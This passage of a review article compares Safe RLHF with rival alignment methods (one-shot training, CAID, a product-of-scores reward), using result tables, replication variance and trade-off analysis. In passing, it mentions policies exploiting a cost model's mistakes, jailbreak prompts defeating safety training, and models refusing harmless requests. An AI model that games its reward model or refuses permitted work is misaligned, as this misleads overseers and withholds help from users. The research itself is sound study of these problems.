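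GPT-4 Turbo also compared the answers of several models with Alpaca-7B's, judging safety on prompts from the Safe RLHF project and helpfulness on ordinary instructions. At any given level of helpfulness, the one-shot models were the safest of those tested, which included Beaver-v1. But this compares several one-shot models, one for each multiplier, with a single published Safe RLHF model, so it doesn't show what Safe RLHF could have achieved at other limits.

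Zhang and colleagues then compared the one-shot method with CAID, which keeps correcting the multiplier as the model trains. Both methods started from Alpaca-7B and used the same scoring models as Huang and colleagues. Zhang's team measured the actual gains in safety and helpfulness for each of seven required gains in safety.

| Required safety gain | Safety, one-shot | Safety, CAID | Helpfulness, one-shot | Helpfulness, CAID |
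|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

One-shot training missed its target five times out of seven, while CAID missed once, by an amount within the margin of error. CAID's results for targets of 3 and 4 are identical, so one of those rows may be a mistake. CAID took about six hours per model, including about two and a half hours to sample and score extra responses.

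No model in the table ended up less safe or less helpful than Alpaca-7B, so none of these runs collapsed, but several ended at dominated policies. The one-shot model with a target of 6 is both safer and more helpful than those with targets of 3, 4 and 5. Exact training at a positive weight could produce this result only if the dominated models had stayed much closer to the reference model. For the model with a target of 3, the difference in helpfulness alone would require a KL divergence at least 11 lower than that of the model with a target of 6. Training therefore probably did stop at worse policies than the same method could reach at a different weight. The loss is moderate, though, and these models were all still much better than the one they started from.

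Zhang and colleagues motivate their work partly by citing earlier studies for the claim that primal-dual methods often fail to converge in practice. They compare CAID only with one-shot training and with DPO on a single goal. Their results therefore show the value of correcting the multiplier during training, which Safe RLHF also does, but not whether Safe RLHF itself fails to converge.

They also trained Llama-2-7B to maximise helpfulness, subject to minimum gains in both harmlessness and humour. The 14 models generally came close to their targets. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 when both required gains were 0.2, but did not improve (−0.02) when both were 1.0. Stricter requirements left less room to improve helpfulness, as expected from a genuine trade-off, but even the strictest model was no worse than its starting point.

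### Safe RLHF as a rival's baseline

Several of the studies in earlier sections trained or tested Safe RLHF models for comparison. These are the closest thing to replications, though each comes from a team with a competing method. Three of the Safe RLHF models can be compared with their starting models, and none ended with worse average scores on both helpfulness and safety. The two that Peng and colleagues tested, based on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, went far below the cost limit but became less helpful. The Mistral-7B model from the GAPO study became more helpful but hardly any safer. If Safe RLHF has a typical failure, it is doing well on one goal and poorly on the other, and the weaker goal varies from one study to another.

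How far each model started from the cost limit may explain part of the difference. Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B began well above it. With the multiplier settings from the first Safe RLHF round, a steady excess of 6 points would push λ from 1 to above 10 in fewer than 20 steps. The model would then learn mainly to avoid harm, and the run might end before it had relearned how to help. Mistral-7B began close to the limit, so λ could fall early and then recover too slowly to matter. This fits the explanation GAPO's developers suggest for their own baseline, but none of these studies tested it by changing only the starting multiplier or its step size.

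Safe RLHF had its weakest result in Pandit and colleagues' work, where their version gave unsafe responses to 43 per cent of jailbreak prompts. This is a serious problem, but jailbreak prompts are deliberate attempts to defeat safety training, and replacing only the cost model reduced the problem.

The clearest case of a language model becoming both less safe and less helpful is still the two Llama runs that Lee and colleagues trained with GPT-4o mini as a judge. Those runs used a single reward and no multiplier, and the models had regained their safety by step 200.

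### How much these comparisons can prove

The models in these comparisons all have about three to seven billion parameters, far fewer than the models that leading developers now deploy. Most were trained from models released in 2023 or 2024. Larger models tend to be better at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones, which should make it easier to find a good compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness, but these experiments cannot show how much easier.

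Most of the studies also use data from the Safe RLHF project and its relative BeaverTails, along with the project's scoring models. When the same cost model trains a policy and then judges it, a policy that exploits the cost model's mistakes scores well. This may be why the verdicts on helpfulness conflict. People and GPT-4 considered Beaver-v3 much more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but in Peng and colleagues' evaluation, a published Safe RLHF model had a slightly lower reward score than Alpaca-7B. The prompts and possibly the model versions differed too, so we can't tell from the conflict which judge was wrong.

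Variation between runs is a bigger problem than most of the papers acknowledge. Huang and colleagues predicted a safety gain of 2.82 for one of their one-shot models and measured a gain between 2.49 and 3.07. Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlapped with theirs, applied the one-shot method to the same starting model with a target of 3 and measured a gain between 0.02 and 0.68. Both teams used the same scoring models, learning rate and KL coefficient, but different batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data. The two results differ by more than two points, several times the width of either interval. The intervals cover only variation from the choice of test prompts and responses, not variation from training the model again.

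Repeating a run is expensive, which probably explains why few teams do it. Liu and colleagues, for example, used one random seed throughout. Each round took Dai and colleagues 10 to 20 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and annotation for the whole project cost about $70,000. At that rate, running each of the seven weights in the sweep five times would take 2,800 to 5,600 processor-hours.

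A team that proposes a new method has little reason to spend weeks tuning Safe RLHF, and a paper whose method loses to the baseline is less likely to be published. Dai and colleagues had reason to tune it well, and they could pick their best checkpoint. A carefully tuned Safe RLHF run therefore probably performs better than the baselines in rival papers, and perhaps less smoothly than the original paper suggests.

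None of these evaluations measures over-refusal well. Dai and colleagues built their test prompts largely around the 14 harm categories and past attacks, and they do not report how often the Beaver models refused harmless questions. A model could therefore do well on their test while refusing many harmless requests. Huang and colleagues come closer to measuring over-refusal because they judged helpfulness on ordinary instructions.

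### A product in place of a penalty

Large developers have options besides a fixed weight and a multiplier. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as a system whose developers had to balance several scores by hand, a task that Safe RLHF's multiplier automates. In the safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe, OpenAI instead calculated the reward for a response by multiplying its helpfulness score by its safety score.

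The three-policy example shows what this changes. Divide each reward by 10 to get a helpfulness score h, and let the safety score s be 1 minus a tenth of the cost. Then the products are

- refuse: 0 × 1 = 0
- comply: 1 × 0 = 0
- careful answer: 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175.

The careful answer scores higher than the other two answers and any random mixture of them, all of which score 0. A fixed penalty cannot make the careful answer score highest at any weight.

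The product works because its implied penalty weight changes from one response to the next. For small changes, one unit of safety is worth h/s units of helpfulness. This weight is about 0.36 for the careful answer and 9 for a very helpful but dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.1. The most harmful responses therefore get the largest penalty weight, and nobody has to find the weight by trial and error.

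In exchange, the developer gives up an explicit cost limit. An answer with a reward of 5 and a cost of 5 has a product of 0.25, so training would prefer it to the careful answer even though it exceeds the cost limit of 3. To exclude serious violations, the safety score has to fall steeply for them, so the difficulty becomes designing the score rather than choosing a weight. Training on the product also cannot improve a model that only gives bare refusals, because they all score 0. OpenAI's method reduces that risk by first teaching the intended kinds of reply through imitation and by giving credit for refusals that offer a useful alternative.

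Yuan and colleagues measured gains over refusal training, and these are the most relevant result for deployed systems because they come from a leading developer and from prompts that resemble real use. But that comparison does not show whether a well-tuned multiplier would have done as well.
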